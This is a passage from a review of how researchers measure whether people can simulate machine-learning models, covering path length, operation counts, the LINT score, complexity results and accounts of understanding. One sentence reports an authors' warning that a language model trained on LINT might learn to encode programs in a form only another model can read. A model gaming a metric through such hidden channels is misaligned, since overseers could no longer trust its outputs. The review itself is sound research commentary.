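Wu and colleagues preferred path length to the total number of nodes because a good tree may settle most cases quickly and need long paths only for a few unusual ones. If a chain of ten questions settles 90% of inputs at the first question and the other 10% at the last, its average path length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, slightly less than the 2 of a balanced tree with only three questions. But a lawyer whose client is in the 10% would still have to follow all ten questions.

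The penalty is hard to use in training, which changes the weights in small steps based on how a slight change in each weight would affect the total. A slight change usually leaves the imitating tree unchanged, but occasionally alters it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and used this smooth estimate as the penalty. On a speech recognition task, a pass through the training data took 3,977 seconds when it included training the second network, compared with 2,116 seconds with an ordinary penalty. The second network needed retraining only once every 25 passes, so the average pass took 2,191 seconds.

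In a test on artificial sequences, networks trained this way reached an AUC of nearly 0.9 when their trees had an average path length of 10. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Networks with ordinary penalties needed trees with an average path length over 25 to reach the same AUC. In predictions for hospital patients with sepsis, tree regularization raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 for trees with path lengths between 2 and 10.

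A person who runs one of these trees is simulating only an approximation of the network. Across the twelve prediction tasks that Wu and colleagues report, the tree's output matched the network's on 81% to 93% of test cases. Someone who ran the tree without mistakes would still get the network's output wrong on the rest.

A sepsis specialist who examined the tree for deaths in hospital noticed that it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But agreement between tree and network was lowest on this task, at 81%, measured on a somewhat smaller network of the same kind, so the strange branches may have been a fault of the tree rather than the network.

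Path length can also leave out part of the work. Wu and colleagues combined a network with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that assigns each hour of a patient's stay to one of a few states, and used the network to correct the simpler model's predictions. For predicting who would need mechanical ventilation, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, while the network alone needed 60. But the 28 covers only the network's corrections, and a person running the whole model by hand would also have to calculate the state probabilities.

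For some problems, no small decision tree imitates an accurate network well. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) divide the inputs into regions that experts choose in advance, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care. They then train the network so that a small tree can imitate it in each region. Simulating a prediction still takes few steps, since a person needs only the tree for the patient's region, but there are more trees to read.

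The earlier paper treats path lengths of up to 25 as short enough to simulate by hand, without an experiment to support that limit. The clinicians whom Wu and colleagues consulted judged whether the questions in the trees made medical sense, but this doesn't show how many people would reach the right leaf.

### Timing a policy as plain Python

Average path length works only for trees, or for models that a tree can imitate. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare trees, linear models and neural networks on the same scale. They studied policies, rules for choosing an action based on a description of the current state. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards.

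They used two proxies for the effort of simulating a policy. The time a computer takes to choose one action stands for the effort of running the policy, and the policy's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it. These correspond to Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability.

Neither proxy means much unless the policies are written in the same way. One of Kohler and colleagues' examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the actions are to push left, do nothing or push right. A linear policy computes a weighted sum for each action and chooses the action with the largest total. A programmer would normally store the weights in a table W and the constants in a list b, and let a numerical library do the rest in one line:

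`action = argmax(W @ state + b)`

Kohler and colleagues "unfold" such a policy, which means rewriting it as plain Python that performs one step after another. With letters in place of the trained weights, the sums become:

`left = w1*position + w2*velocity + b1`

`nothing = w3*position + w4*velocity + b2`

`right = w5*position + w6*velocity + b3`

The program then picks the largest of the three. By the pencil-and-paper rule, the whole calculation takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, or 14 operations. The unfolded version shows all of them, while the single line looks the same however many weights W contains.

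Without unfolding, the scores barely differed between policies. One would expect this of the timings, because numerical libraries do their arithmetic in fast compiled code. For a small model, most of the time is spent calling the library, and a few dozen extra multiplications add almost nothing. A person, however, has to do every multiplication in turn. Slack and colleagues had likewise counted operations in plain Python instead of compiled code.

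Timing an unfolded policy amounts to counting its operations, with each weighted by how long the computer takes to run it. Researchers don't have to decide what to count, but the weights may be wrong for people. Python spends much of its time handling each instruction, so it takes about as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, while a person takes far longer to multiply. Times also depend on the machine and the version of Python, so two laboratories can't compare them directly, as they could compare operation counts.

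### What 40,000 policies showed

Kohler and colleagues used distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the actions of a large trained network, to produce about 40,000 policies for tasks ranging from simple control problems to Atari video games. They scored each policy on both proxies and on reward.

Trees took less time to run, but networks were sometimes smaller. For example, the network in Slack and colleagues' worksheet has only 25 parameters, but running it takes 47 operations. A balanced tree with six levels has 63 questions and 64 outputs, but running it takes only six comparisons.

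The best trade-off between reward and the interpretability scores also varied by task. A neural network had the best trade-off in LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft, and a tree had the best in the video game Pong. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, another video game. One possible reason for the LunarLander result is that a safe landing depends on combinations of speed, angle and position, which a network can compute directly. A tree needs many questions to do the same, as it did on Slack and colleagues' rotated data.

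If these scores are right, a developer who always chooses a tree because trees are considered interpretable will sometimes choose a model that earns less reward and is harder to simulate than an alternative. That would support Lipton's view that researchers should judge models individually rather than by type.

It is harder to say whether the scores are right. Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants. They argue that their proxies lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than networks. The experiments by Silva and Paleja and their colleagues did find that people were faster with trees. But even a crude proxy can match that finding. Counting only multiplications would also put ordinary trees ahead of networks, since the trees have none, and so would giving every tree a score of 1 and every network 0.

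The agreement also covers the results that were least in doubt. Earlier studies that favour trees in general can't confirm the surprising new finding that a network can offer the best trade-off, as in LunarLander. An experiment could give people the LunarLander network and a tree that earns about the same reward, and ask them to work out the next action in several states. If people were faster and more accurate with the network, the proxies would have predicted a result that goes against the usual preference for trees.

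Kohler and colleagues also measured how long formal verification takes. In formal verification, a program proves that a policy has some property for every state in a range, for example that it always brakes above a certain speed. A person who runs a policy by hand checks only one state at a time, so verification time is relevant to a different reason for wanting simple policies. Because they timed only networks, we can't tell from their results whether a tree and a network with the same score are equally easy to verify.

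### Asking a language model to explain the program

Other researchers have replaced the human participant with language models. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, propose the LINT score for policies written as short programs with loops and conditions. One language model describes the program's behaviour in ordinary language. A second checks that the description doesn't contain programming jargon or line-by-line instructions. A third tries to reconstruct the program from the description alone. The score measures how similarly the original and the reconstruction behave, for instance by the share of states in which they choose the same action. Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 for all three roles and averaged five attempts.

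The score was first tested by adding useless code to programs. In MicroRTS, a strategy game, agreement between the original and reconstructed programs fell from 0.72 to 0.65 with short additions and to 0.58 with longer ones. In Karel, where a program steers a robot around a grid, it fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and then to 0.09. One of the Karel additions is a loop that starts only if the robot is standing on a marker, which in that task happens only at the end. The loop gives a reader five more lines to understand but would hardly change an operation count.

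Bashir and colleagues then recruited 60 people to judge four MicroRTS programs and 33 to judge five Karel programs. Participants rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5 and chose which of several videos showed what the program does, which is a form of forward simulation. The table gives the averages for Karel. Its last column gives GPT-4's scores when Bashir and colleagues directly asked it to rate each program from 0 to 1.

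| Karel program | LINT score | People's rating (1–5) | Chose the right video | GPT-4's direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.93 | 4.3 | 75% | 0.82 |
| Maze | 0.63 | 4.0 | 69% | 0.58 |
| FourCorners | 0.01 | 2.9 | 56% | 0.66 |
| Seeder | 0.02 | 2.5 | 66% | 0.73 |
| TopOff | 0.05 | 3.1 | 31% | 0.72 |

The LINT score separates the two programs that people rated as easy from the three they rated as hard, but GPT-4's direct ratings don't. The LINT score's correlation with people's ratings was 0.45 in Karel and 0.28 in MicroRTS, compared with 0.02 for GPT-4's direct ratings.

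The correlation with choosing the right video was weaker, at 0.20 in Karel and 0.13 in MicroRTS. This comparison is more relevant to simulatability because people can feel they understand a program and still predict it wrongly. Seeder and TopOff both have LINT scores near zero, but twice as many people chose the right video for Seeder. Some participants said they could easily rule out some of the Seeder videos, which may explain part of the gap. All four correlations are statistically significant, but one study used only five programs and the other only four.

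LINT gives a program a high score if a short description captures what it does, rather than measuring how much work it takes to run. This is closer to Michie's idea of a human-intelligible program than to a human-executable one. Bashir and colleagues expect neural networks to score badly because nobody can describe their behaviour by looking at the weights. That is probably true even of the worksheet network, which a patient person can run in a few minutes.

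Kohler and colleagues object to the cost of the LINT score. Scoring 40,000 policies would take at least 600,000 calls to a language model, since each policy requires five attempts with at least three calls each, whereas timing an unfolded policy takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Falling prices weaken this objection. A more lasting problem is that the score depends on which language model computes it. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's knowledge may not match the user's. A much stronger model than GPT-4 might reconstruct programs that no participant could follow, which would raise the scores even though the programs were no easier for people to understand.

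They also warn against using LINT as a training target, because the model that writes the descriptions might learn to pass on the program in a form that only the reconstructing model can use. Measuring run time avoids this problem, though training may still find policies that are quick to run and hard to follow.

### Counting the conditions a reviewer has to check

By 2026, developers could get a similar count from a software library. HUGIML's *Complexity units*, a documentation page for a Python package, describes a function that counts "instance inspection units" for each prediction. For a tree, this is the number of conditions on the path the input takes. For a model that adds up many trees, it is the total over the paths the input takes through all the trees. A separate function counts "model inspection units", which cover every path in the model.

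*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) applies the two counts to several methods on twelve datasets, most of them medical. One of the methods is Krishnamoorthy's own, RPTE, which combines a few small trees that share no features. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses a table to look up a contribution for each feature and for some pairs of features, then adds the contributions. XGBoost adds the outputs of many small trees. The figures are averages over the datasets.

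| Method | Units for one prediction | Units for the whole model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPTE | 30.0 | 72 | 0.830 |
| EBM | 28.7 | 13,597 | 0.853 |
| XGBoost | 279.2 | 1,773 | 0.838 |

RPTE and EBM take almost the same number of operations for one prediction, but the whole EBM is nearly 190 times as large on average and about 14 times as large by the median. The average exaggerates the difference because almost nine-tenths of the EBM figure comes from a single dataset of brain recordings with 178 features. A prediction uses only one entry from each of an EBM's tables, while a person inspecting the whole model has to read every entry. The lawyer with one client could therefore choose the EBM, which is also more accurate on average, but a regulator who has to approve the entire model would have good reason to prefer RPTE.

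The definition of a unit is again a matter of choice. For RuleFit, a method that adds up weighted if-then rules, Krishnamoorthy reports about 78 units both for one prediction and for the whole model, which suggests that the paper counts every rule on every run. According to its documentation, the software counts only the rules that apply to the input. Someone working by hand has to check at least one of a rule's conditions to know that it doesn't apply, so the software's count is too low for them. The paper's count may be too high, since Lage and colleagues' participants seemed to skip irrelevant rules quickly.

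The units also leave out arithmetic. A feature in a weighted sum counts as one unit, the same as a yes-or-no question in a tree, although the person has to multiply it by a weight and add the result. Krishnamoorthy says that the counts measure how many conditions an auditor has to verify, not how difficult each one is. He also judges that a person can read a model with 75 units in full, while one with 1,247 needs automated tools. This judgement is plausible, but it isn't the result of a test.

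*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) makes a count part of training by limiting the number of patterns, features and feature pairs a model may use. On 40 datasets, the resulting models had roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components than tuned ensembles of trees, and their average AUC was within 1.4 percentage points of the ensembles' average. Unlike in tree regularization, the limit applies to the model that makes the predictions, so a person who works through that model gets its actual output.

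### Making policies smaller

Much recent work on reinforcement learning limits the size of a policy without measuring how much work a run takes. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) caps its programs at a depth of 4 on the grounds that people find large programs hard to understand. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, build on Kohler and colleagues' benchmark but use only trees, which they score by the number of leaves. That number doesn't depend on how the tree is coded, so the scores are comparable without unfolding.

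Ringer and Tokic start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves that imitate trained networks, then remove branches while checking the reward. In one version of LunarLander, a tree with 1,024 leaves had an average reward of 237. Pruning it to 116 leaves reduced the reward to 138, but at 32 leaves the reward was back up to 206. This recovery may be partly luck, because rewards varied a lot between attempts, but in some other tasks pruning raised the reward above that of the original tree. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the removed branches had fitted quirks of the training data.

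Removing many leaves from a tree need not make a run much shorter. If both trees were balanced, going from 1,024 leaves to 32 would shorten a run only from ten questions to five. Ringer and Tokic's main method may shorten runs even less, because it first removes the parts of the tree that the policy visits least often. Those parts add little to the average path length, so Wu and colleagues' penalty does little to discourage them. Pruning could therefore greatly reduce a tree's leaf count while barely changing its average path length. That would help someone who wants to read the whole policy but make little difference to someone running it on a typical state.

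Ringer and Tokic say that trees have consistently beaten neural policies in studies with people, but the two works they cite for this are a position paper and Lipton's essay, which contains no experiment. They are more careful about their own proxy, noting that a larger tree with clear features might be easier to read than a smaller one and calling for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

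Some researchers still test people. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) had 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning work out the actions of a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man, and recorded their speed and accuracy. *ReShap* used almost the same design. Each experiment used a single tree, so neither can show whether policies with longer running times, larger sizes or more leaves are harder for people to simulate.

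## What does an operation count leave out?

An operation count describes one run of one program, and different programs can compute the same model. The logistic regression with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 takes 9 operations by the pencil-and-paper rule. But a person who wants only the yes-or-no answer can skip the probability and check whether the total is at least 0, which takes two multiplications, two additions and one comparison, or 5 operations.

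*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the short version for all its networks, because a trained network's yes-or-no decision depends only on its final total. Using the short version for the network in Slack and colleagues' worksheet lowers the count from 47 to 43. The worksheet also prints several weights as 0. If they are exactly 0 rather than rounded, one neuron in the second layer has no effect on the answer. Leaving out that neuron and one other product with a weight of 0 lowers the count to 32 without changing the network's answer for any input.

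One way to make the counts comparable is to write every model in the same plain style before counting, as Kohler and colleagues did by unfolding their policies. But this includes steps that a person would skip, such as multiplying by 0. Another way is to count the steps in the shortest known procedure, which is closer to what an expert would do. But this assumes that the person knows the procedure, and the count can fall when someone discovers a shortcut, even though the model hasn't changed. The developer also has to specify which output the count is for. A lawyer verifying a risk score, for example, needs the probability itself, which takes all the steps up to the last comparison.

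Harvey Mudd College's *Operation Counting Pros and Cons*, a page from a computer science course, warns that it may not be obvious which operations to count. It suggests a coarser analysis that looks only for big differences between algorithms. Saving four operations hardly matters in a logistic regression with 1,000 features, which takes 2,005, but it removes almost half the work in one with two features, which people are far more likely to run by hand.

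### A short run through a huge model

A balanced tree with 20 levels has 1,048,576 leaves, but a run takes only 62 operations by the formula 3d + 2. Printed with 50 questions to a page, the tree would fill about 21,000 pages, more than anyone could take in.

The extreme case is a look-up table, which can replace any model with yes-or-no features and has one row for each possible input. With 30 features, the table has 2^30 rows, or just over a billion, but a run takes only one look-up. A developer who had to minimise the operation count could convert an opaque network into such a table and get the best possible score, although the table would be even less readable than the network.

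Researchers usually report model size separately, as Kohler and colleagues do, but size also affects how long a run takes. The count treats a memory access as one operation whether the value is on the same page or 10,000 pages away, and a person with a printed tree would spend much of the run turning pages. Software that displays one question at a time would remove most of this problem.

### Long calculations that are easy to understand

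Adding a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, about 16 times the count for the million-leaf tree. Yet anyone who can add understands the calculation completely. If one number rises by 5, they know the total does too, without redoing the sum.

The count still helps predict whether a person can run the model without a mistake. If a person gets 99% of additions right, the chance of finishing all 999 without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. Slack and colleagues describe being able to run a model and predict the effect of a change as a minimum requirement for calling it locally interpretable. The long sum is an awkward case for this view, because most people would fail to run it by hand but would still understand it better than a tree they could run easily.

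Parity shows the same problem with what-if tasks. The parity of 30 bits (digits that are each 0 or 1) is odd if an odd number of them are 1. Computing it requires checking all 30 bits, but changing any single bit always changes the answer. Someone who knows the original answer can do the what-if task without checking the bits again, but Slack and colleagues' method would assign the task the operation count of a complete run.

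Adding a measure of size doesn't help here. A decision tree for parity has 30 questions on every path and over a billion leaves. A tree of the same shape with random answers at its leaves has the same size and operation count, but a person can't use its output for one input to predict its output for the next.

A measure based on the shortest description of a model would separate the two trees, since parity can be described in one word, while the random answers can't be described in much less space than a full list. The LINT score is an attempt at something similar, and tests whether a language model can rebuild a program from a description. But the length of a description depends on what the reader already knows, and a model with a short description can still take far too long to run, like the chess program that contains only the rules.

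### Names and layout

The operation count is the same whether a feature is called "a" or "age". A person who sees an age of 340 will suspect a typing mistake, but would have no reason to question a = 340. Familiar names may also cause errors in a simulation task, if people give the answer they consider sensible instead of the one the model would produce. Lipton uses the term decomposability for whether the parts of a model have a meaning, and it is probably better to assess this separately than to include it in the operation count.

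The effect of layout is harder to separate from the work of running the model. Naming the intermediate concepts in Lage and colleagues' rules slowed people down, even though it didn't change what the rules meant. Slack and colleagues say they didn't test other types of model with operation counts as high as their networks' because of the screen space those models might need. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing models in the same format, but a tree diagram will always look different from a worksheet of sums.

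### Comparing models by the questions they can answer

Barceló and colleagues compare types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their outputs, and ignore the cost of a single run. They imagine a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. When an author asks why the model rejected a paper, the editor could answer in several ways:

- A better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. This answers the question of the smallest change: can changing at most k features change the output?
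- The paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and the model rejects all such papers. This is a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. The question is whether there is one with at most k features.
- The model accepts only 1 in 20 papers that don't cite the journal. This comes from counting completions, which means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes".

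A fourth question is whether a proposed set of feature values is a sufficient reason. The lawyer in Slack and colleagues' example might ask any of these questions. The smallest change that would alter the result shows how close the client was to a different one, and a sufficient reason shows which details of the case were enough to determine the result, whatever the other details were.

The analysis covers three types of model with yes-or-no features. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that separate branches can rejoin, and no path tests the same feature twice. A perceptron is a single weighted sum with a threshold, like the short version of logistic regression. Multilayer networks are neural networks like the one in the worksheet.

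| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe there is none, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For coNP-complete problems, it can quickly check a counterexample instead. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, with no polynomial-time method even for a computer that could solve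 any NP problem in one step. #P-complete problems involve counting all the solutions, which is thought to be harder again.

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into a strictly easier complexity class for the first type. By this standard, decision diagrams are more interpretable than multilayer networks on every question, and perceptrons are more interpretable than multilayer networks on every question except counting. Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are more interpretable than the other overall. They also find that shallow networks can be more interpretable than deep ones. Under a standard type of assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is easier with 6 layers than with 36.

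### Why runs are cheap and questions are not

Running a model on one input takes polynomial time for all three types. A run follows one path through a decision diagram, and in the other two types it calculates each weighted sum once. The questions also concern other inputs, and a model with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible inputs. How hard the questions are to answer depends on whether the model's structure provides a way to avoid trying them all.

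Suppose a perceptron has weights 5, 3, −2 and 1 and a constant of −2, and the input is 1, 1, 0, 1. The total is 5 + 3 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 7, so the answer is "yes". Changing the features one at a time would lower the total by 5, 3, 2 and 1. No single change makes the total negative, but changing the first two features lowers it by 8, to −1, so the smallest change that reverses the answer involves two features. The first feature alone is a sufficient reason for the "yes", because changing all the others lowers the total by only 6, to 1.

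This works because each feature affects the total independently of the others, so it is enough to start with the largest effects. In a multilayer network, changing one feature may have no effect until a second change raises a neuron's total from negative to positive, so the best pair of changes may be two that have no effect separately.

For a decision diagram, a computer can find the smallest change in one pass, working up from the leaves. At each question, it compares how many changes are needed if the current answer stays the same with how many are needed if that answer changes. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder, because the reason may not follow the path of the run. In the small tree from the first example, the input a = 2, b = −1 passes through a question about each feature, but b = −1 leads to "no" on both branches, so b alone is a sufficient reason. In a large tree,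 the computer may have to consider a huge number of combinations of features.

This approach doesn't solve the problem of size. Polynomial time is relative to the size of the model, so a single pass through the million-leaf tree counts as easy, though no person could do it. The look-up table already contains every possible input, so a computer can answer all four questions in polynomial time by going through the rows. A billion-row table therefore ranks among the most interpretable models by this standard, as it does by the operation count.

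### Later results

Combining models can make the questions much harder to answer while adding little to the operation count. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, which combine several models by voting. Using two linear models instead of one roughly doubles the work of a run but makes finding the smallest change NP-complete. The proof uses the problem of choosing numbers that add up to an exact target. One weighted sum can test whether the total is at least the target and another whether it is at most the target, so both tests pass only when the total equals the target.

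With a fixed number of trees, by contrast, a computer can answer every question in the table in polynomial time except the one about the smallest sufficient reason, although the exponent rises with the number of trees. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. An operation count can also favor fewer, deeper trees, since three trees with 20 levels take 60 comparisons, while 100 trees with three levels take 300.

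The form of a model also matters. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for trees, even though decision sets look easy to understand because they consist of separate if-then rules. For a single tree, a computer can find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features in polynomial time. For a decision set, this is coNP-hard even if every rule is short. Many of their proofs relate such questions to whether a model gives the same output for every input. A computer can check this for a tree by looking at the leaves, but for a decision set it may have to search for an input that no rule covers.

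Other work studies the whole model instead of one output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) calls a type of model more locally interpretable if explaining one output is strictly easier than the corresponding task for the whole model, and more globally interpretable if the reverse is true. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found cases where the whole model is easier to explain. They looked for sets of features that preserve the output with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, and that have no unnecessary members. Finding such a set for one output is NP-hard even for a decision tree, but finding one that reaches the chosen probability on average over all inputs takes polynomial time.

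Adding a feature to the fixed set never lowers the average probability across all inputs, so a computer can remove features one by one until no more can be removed. But for a single input, adding a feature can lower the probability, so this method may stop too early.

### Does worst-case hardness matter for small models?

These results describe how hard the worst cases become as models grow. A small network that computes parity belongs to a type for which finding the smallest input change that flips the output is NP-complete, but for parity the answer is always one bit. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that a less worst-case analysis might better reflect how hard models are to interpret in practice. They don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they point out that the ranking of models depends on which questions one chooses.

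Even for a tree, a question can be hard to answer if it is complicated enough. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove this in *ExplAIner* for an earlier language in which users could write their own questions about a model. Their new language restricts the questions so that a computer can answer each one about a tree with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. SAT solvers can take a very long time in the worst case, but Arenas and colleagues note that the tree-based models in this field are often of moderate size and that researchers have successfully used solvers to explain them.

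*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence for neural networks that add up separate components, each of which uses only a few features. The paper proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even with a fixed limit on the number of features per component. But when the components overlap little enough to form small separate groups, its method finds the smallest reason in far fewer steps. The method's average time on each of nine standard datasets ranged from 40 seconds to about 14 minutes. For the COMPAS dataset, the smallest reasons contained about 20% of the features on average.

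The guarantee in these tests covers only small changes to the other features, so it is weaker than a sufficient reason in Barceló and colleagues' sense. The method also had much more trouble on one dataset when components could use four features at a time. Kohler and colleagues measured verification times that grew exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to run, even though the largest had only two layers of 16 neurons.

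When a small change to the input is enough to change a model's output, a computer can often find it by trial and error. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that this works for any model that takes little computation to run. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 4,525 ways to change up to three of them, so a computer can check whether any of these changes affects the output in 4,525 runs. With 1,000 features, there are about 167 million. The total work is the number of runs multiplied by the number of operations in each, so the operation count still matters here.

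People reach the limit of trial and error much sooner. With ten yes-or-no features, a network shaped like the one in the worksheet has 1,024 possible inputs. The first layer only multiplies by 0 or 1, so each input needs just the 12 multiplications in the other layers. At ten seconds per multiplication, running every input would take about 34 hours, not counting the additions. For a weighted sum of ten features, a person can find the smallest change in a few minutes by ranking the features by their effect and subtracting the largest effects until the answer changes.

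## Does being able to run a model help people understand and use it?

A better operation count would be of little use if people learned nothing about a model by running it. Someone can fill in every blank on Slack and colleagues' neural network worksheet, get the model's output, and still not know why it is "no" rather than "yes".

### A person can run any program by hand

Each step of a computer program is simple enough to do with pencil and paper. Given enough paper and time, a person could run any model this way, however large. Being able to run a model by hand in principle therefore can't distinguish clear models from opaque ones.

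Lipton's definition requires the person to finish the calculation in reasonable time, which rules out a network that needs centuries of multiplication. But then a clear model differs from an opaque one only in the length of the calculation. Someone who lived long enough to finish the multiplications would have the correct output, but probably little understanding of the model.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about computer simulations, such as climate simulations. As Beisbart (2021) recounts in *Opacity thought through*, Durán and Formanek called a simulation opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. They took the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 cases, too many for a person to work through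 in a reasonable time.

Beisbart thinks this definition is too narrow. He imagines "super-scientist Susan", who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. Susan may know that a variable v is above 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. She may still not know that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. Beisbart thinks Susan lacks understanding, because understanding requires grasping such connections and being able to draw conclusions about slightly different cases.

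The second of these abilities is close to what people need for a what-if task. Slack and colleagues include such tasks in their definition of local interpretability, so they already ask for part of what Susan lacks. Beisbart asks for more. His example is a climate model that predicted a rise of 0.44 metres in average sea level between 1990 and 2100. A scientist who understood this result could say how it would change if the model treated clouds differently. They could also say what change to the model or its starting conditions would have given a rise of 0.32 metres instead.

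Scientists can answer some of these questions by changing the simulation and running it again. Beisbart replies that this takes so much computing time that the conclusions remain hard to reach. That is a good reply for climate models but a weak one for small models. Someone who can run a two-feature logistic regression in a minute can change a feature and see the effect in another minute, and will probably see the pattern after a few tries. Being able to run a small model therefore gives people some of the understanding that Beisbart wants.

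### Running a model from memory

One idea from discussions of AI safety is to let a person study the model for a few hours, then take it away and ask them to work out its outputs for some new inputs, with unlimited blank paper and time. Someone who can only follow written steps will fail, because they no longer have the steps in front of them.

The main example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose a move by trying out many possible continuations. A powerful version isn't simulatable by Lipton's definition, because if it were, people could play as well as the program by copying its steps. Yet a person can learn the method in an hour and then carry it out on paper, even if a single move takes a very long time. By contrast, a person who had spent hours studying the weights of an image-classifying neural network would not know how to classify a new image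 once the weights were taken away.

The chess program that contains only the rules does better on this test than Thompson's table of positions, as it does under Michie's idea of a human-intelligible program. Large decision trees fail the test. Nobody could memorise a tree of 1,023 questions, even though each run uses only ten of them.

A different problem with small models is that people can memorise them. A determined person could learn all 25 parameters of the worksheet network by rote and pass the test without understanding the network any better than someone with the worksheet in front of them.

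### Is a short description enough?

A person is most likely to pass the memory test if the model has a short description, so compressibility may be the real difference between clear and opaque models. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues for something like this. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students learn to understand those lines. After training, researchers also have every weight and can inspect any step of any run. But Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog, which puts these researchers in much the same position as Susan.

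Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, and people have largely failed to distil it into instruction books. A network that plays Go well has to reflect the game's complexity. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least so far, people need a compact description of a system before they can meaningfully understand it.

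Even if a model must have a short description for people to understand it, that may not be enough, because people also have to find the description. A million digits of π have a very short description, but they look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them. A network could likewise have a short description that nobody has discovered.

A short description can also be hard to use. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of the Sheffer stroke, a logical operation in which A ↑ B means "not both A and B". It can define "and", "or", "not" and all the other usual logical operations, but the resulting formulas are usually longer. "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), which takes three operations instead of one, and "A if and only if B" takes eleven when expanded from "A implies B, and B implies A".

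Queloz and Beckmann describe this trade-off with a standard formula from information theory. A model M compresses some data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of what a person still has to write down once they have the model. The Sheffer stroke makes L(M) smaller but L(D|M) larger.

Queloz and Beckmann also reject the proposal, made by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and others, that compression is the same as understanding. The astronomer Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by abbreviating recurring terms, but only Kepler's version helps anyone predict where Venus will be next. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "shadow" of understanding. People who understand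 how a subject fits together can predict much of it and so have less to store, but people can also save space without understanding the subject. Similarly, packing a network's weights into a smaller file does not make the network any clearer.

Queloz and Beckmann list several signs of understanding, including accurate predictions, answers to what-if questions and success on hard cases. Experiments can test for all of these. Such tests are also useful for practical reasons. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may prevent the models from working reliably in new settings or worsen the decisions clinicians make with them. By that standard, simulatability is valuable if it helps people make better decisions.

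### Estimating apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments on this question, with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

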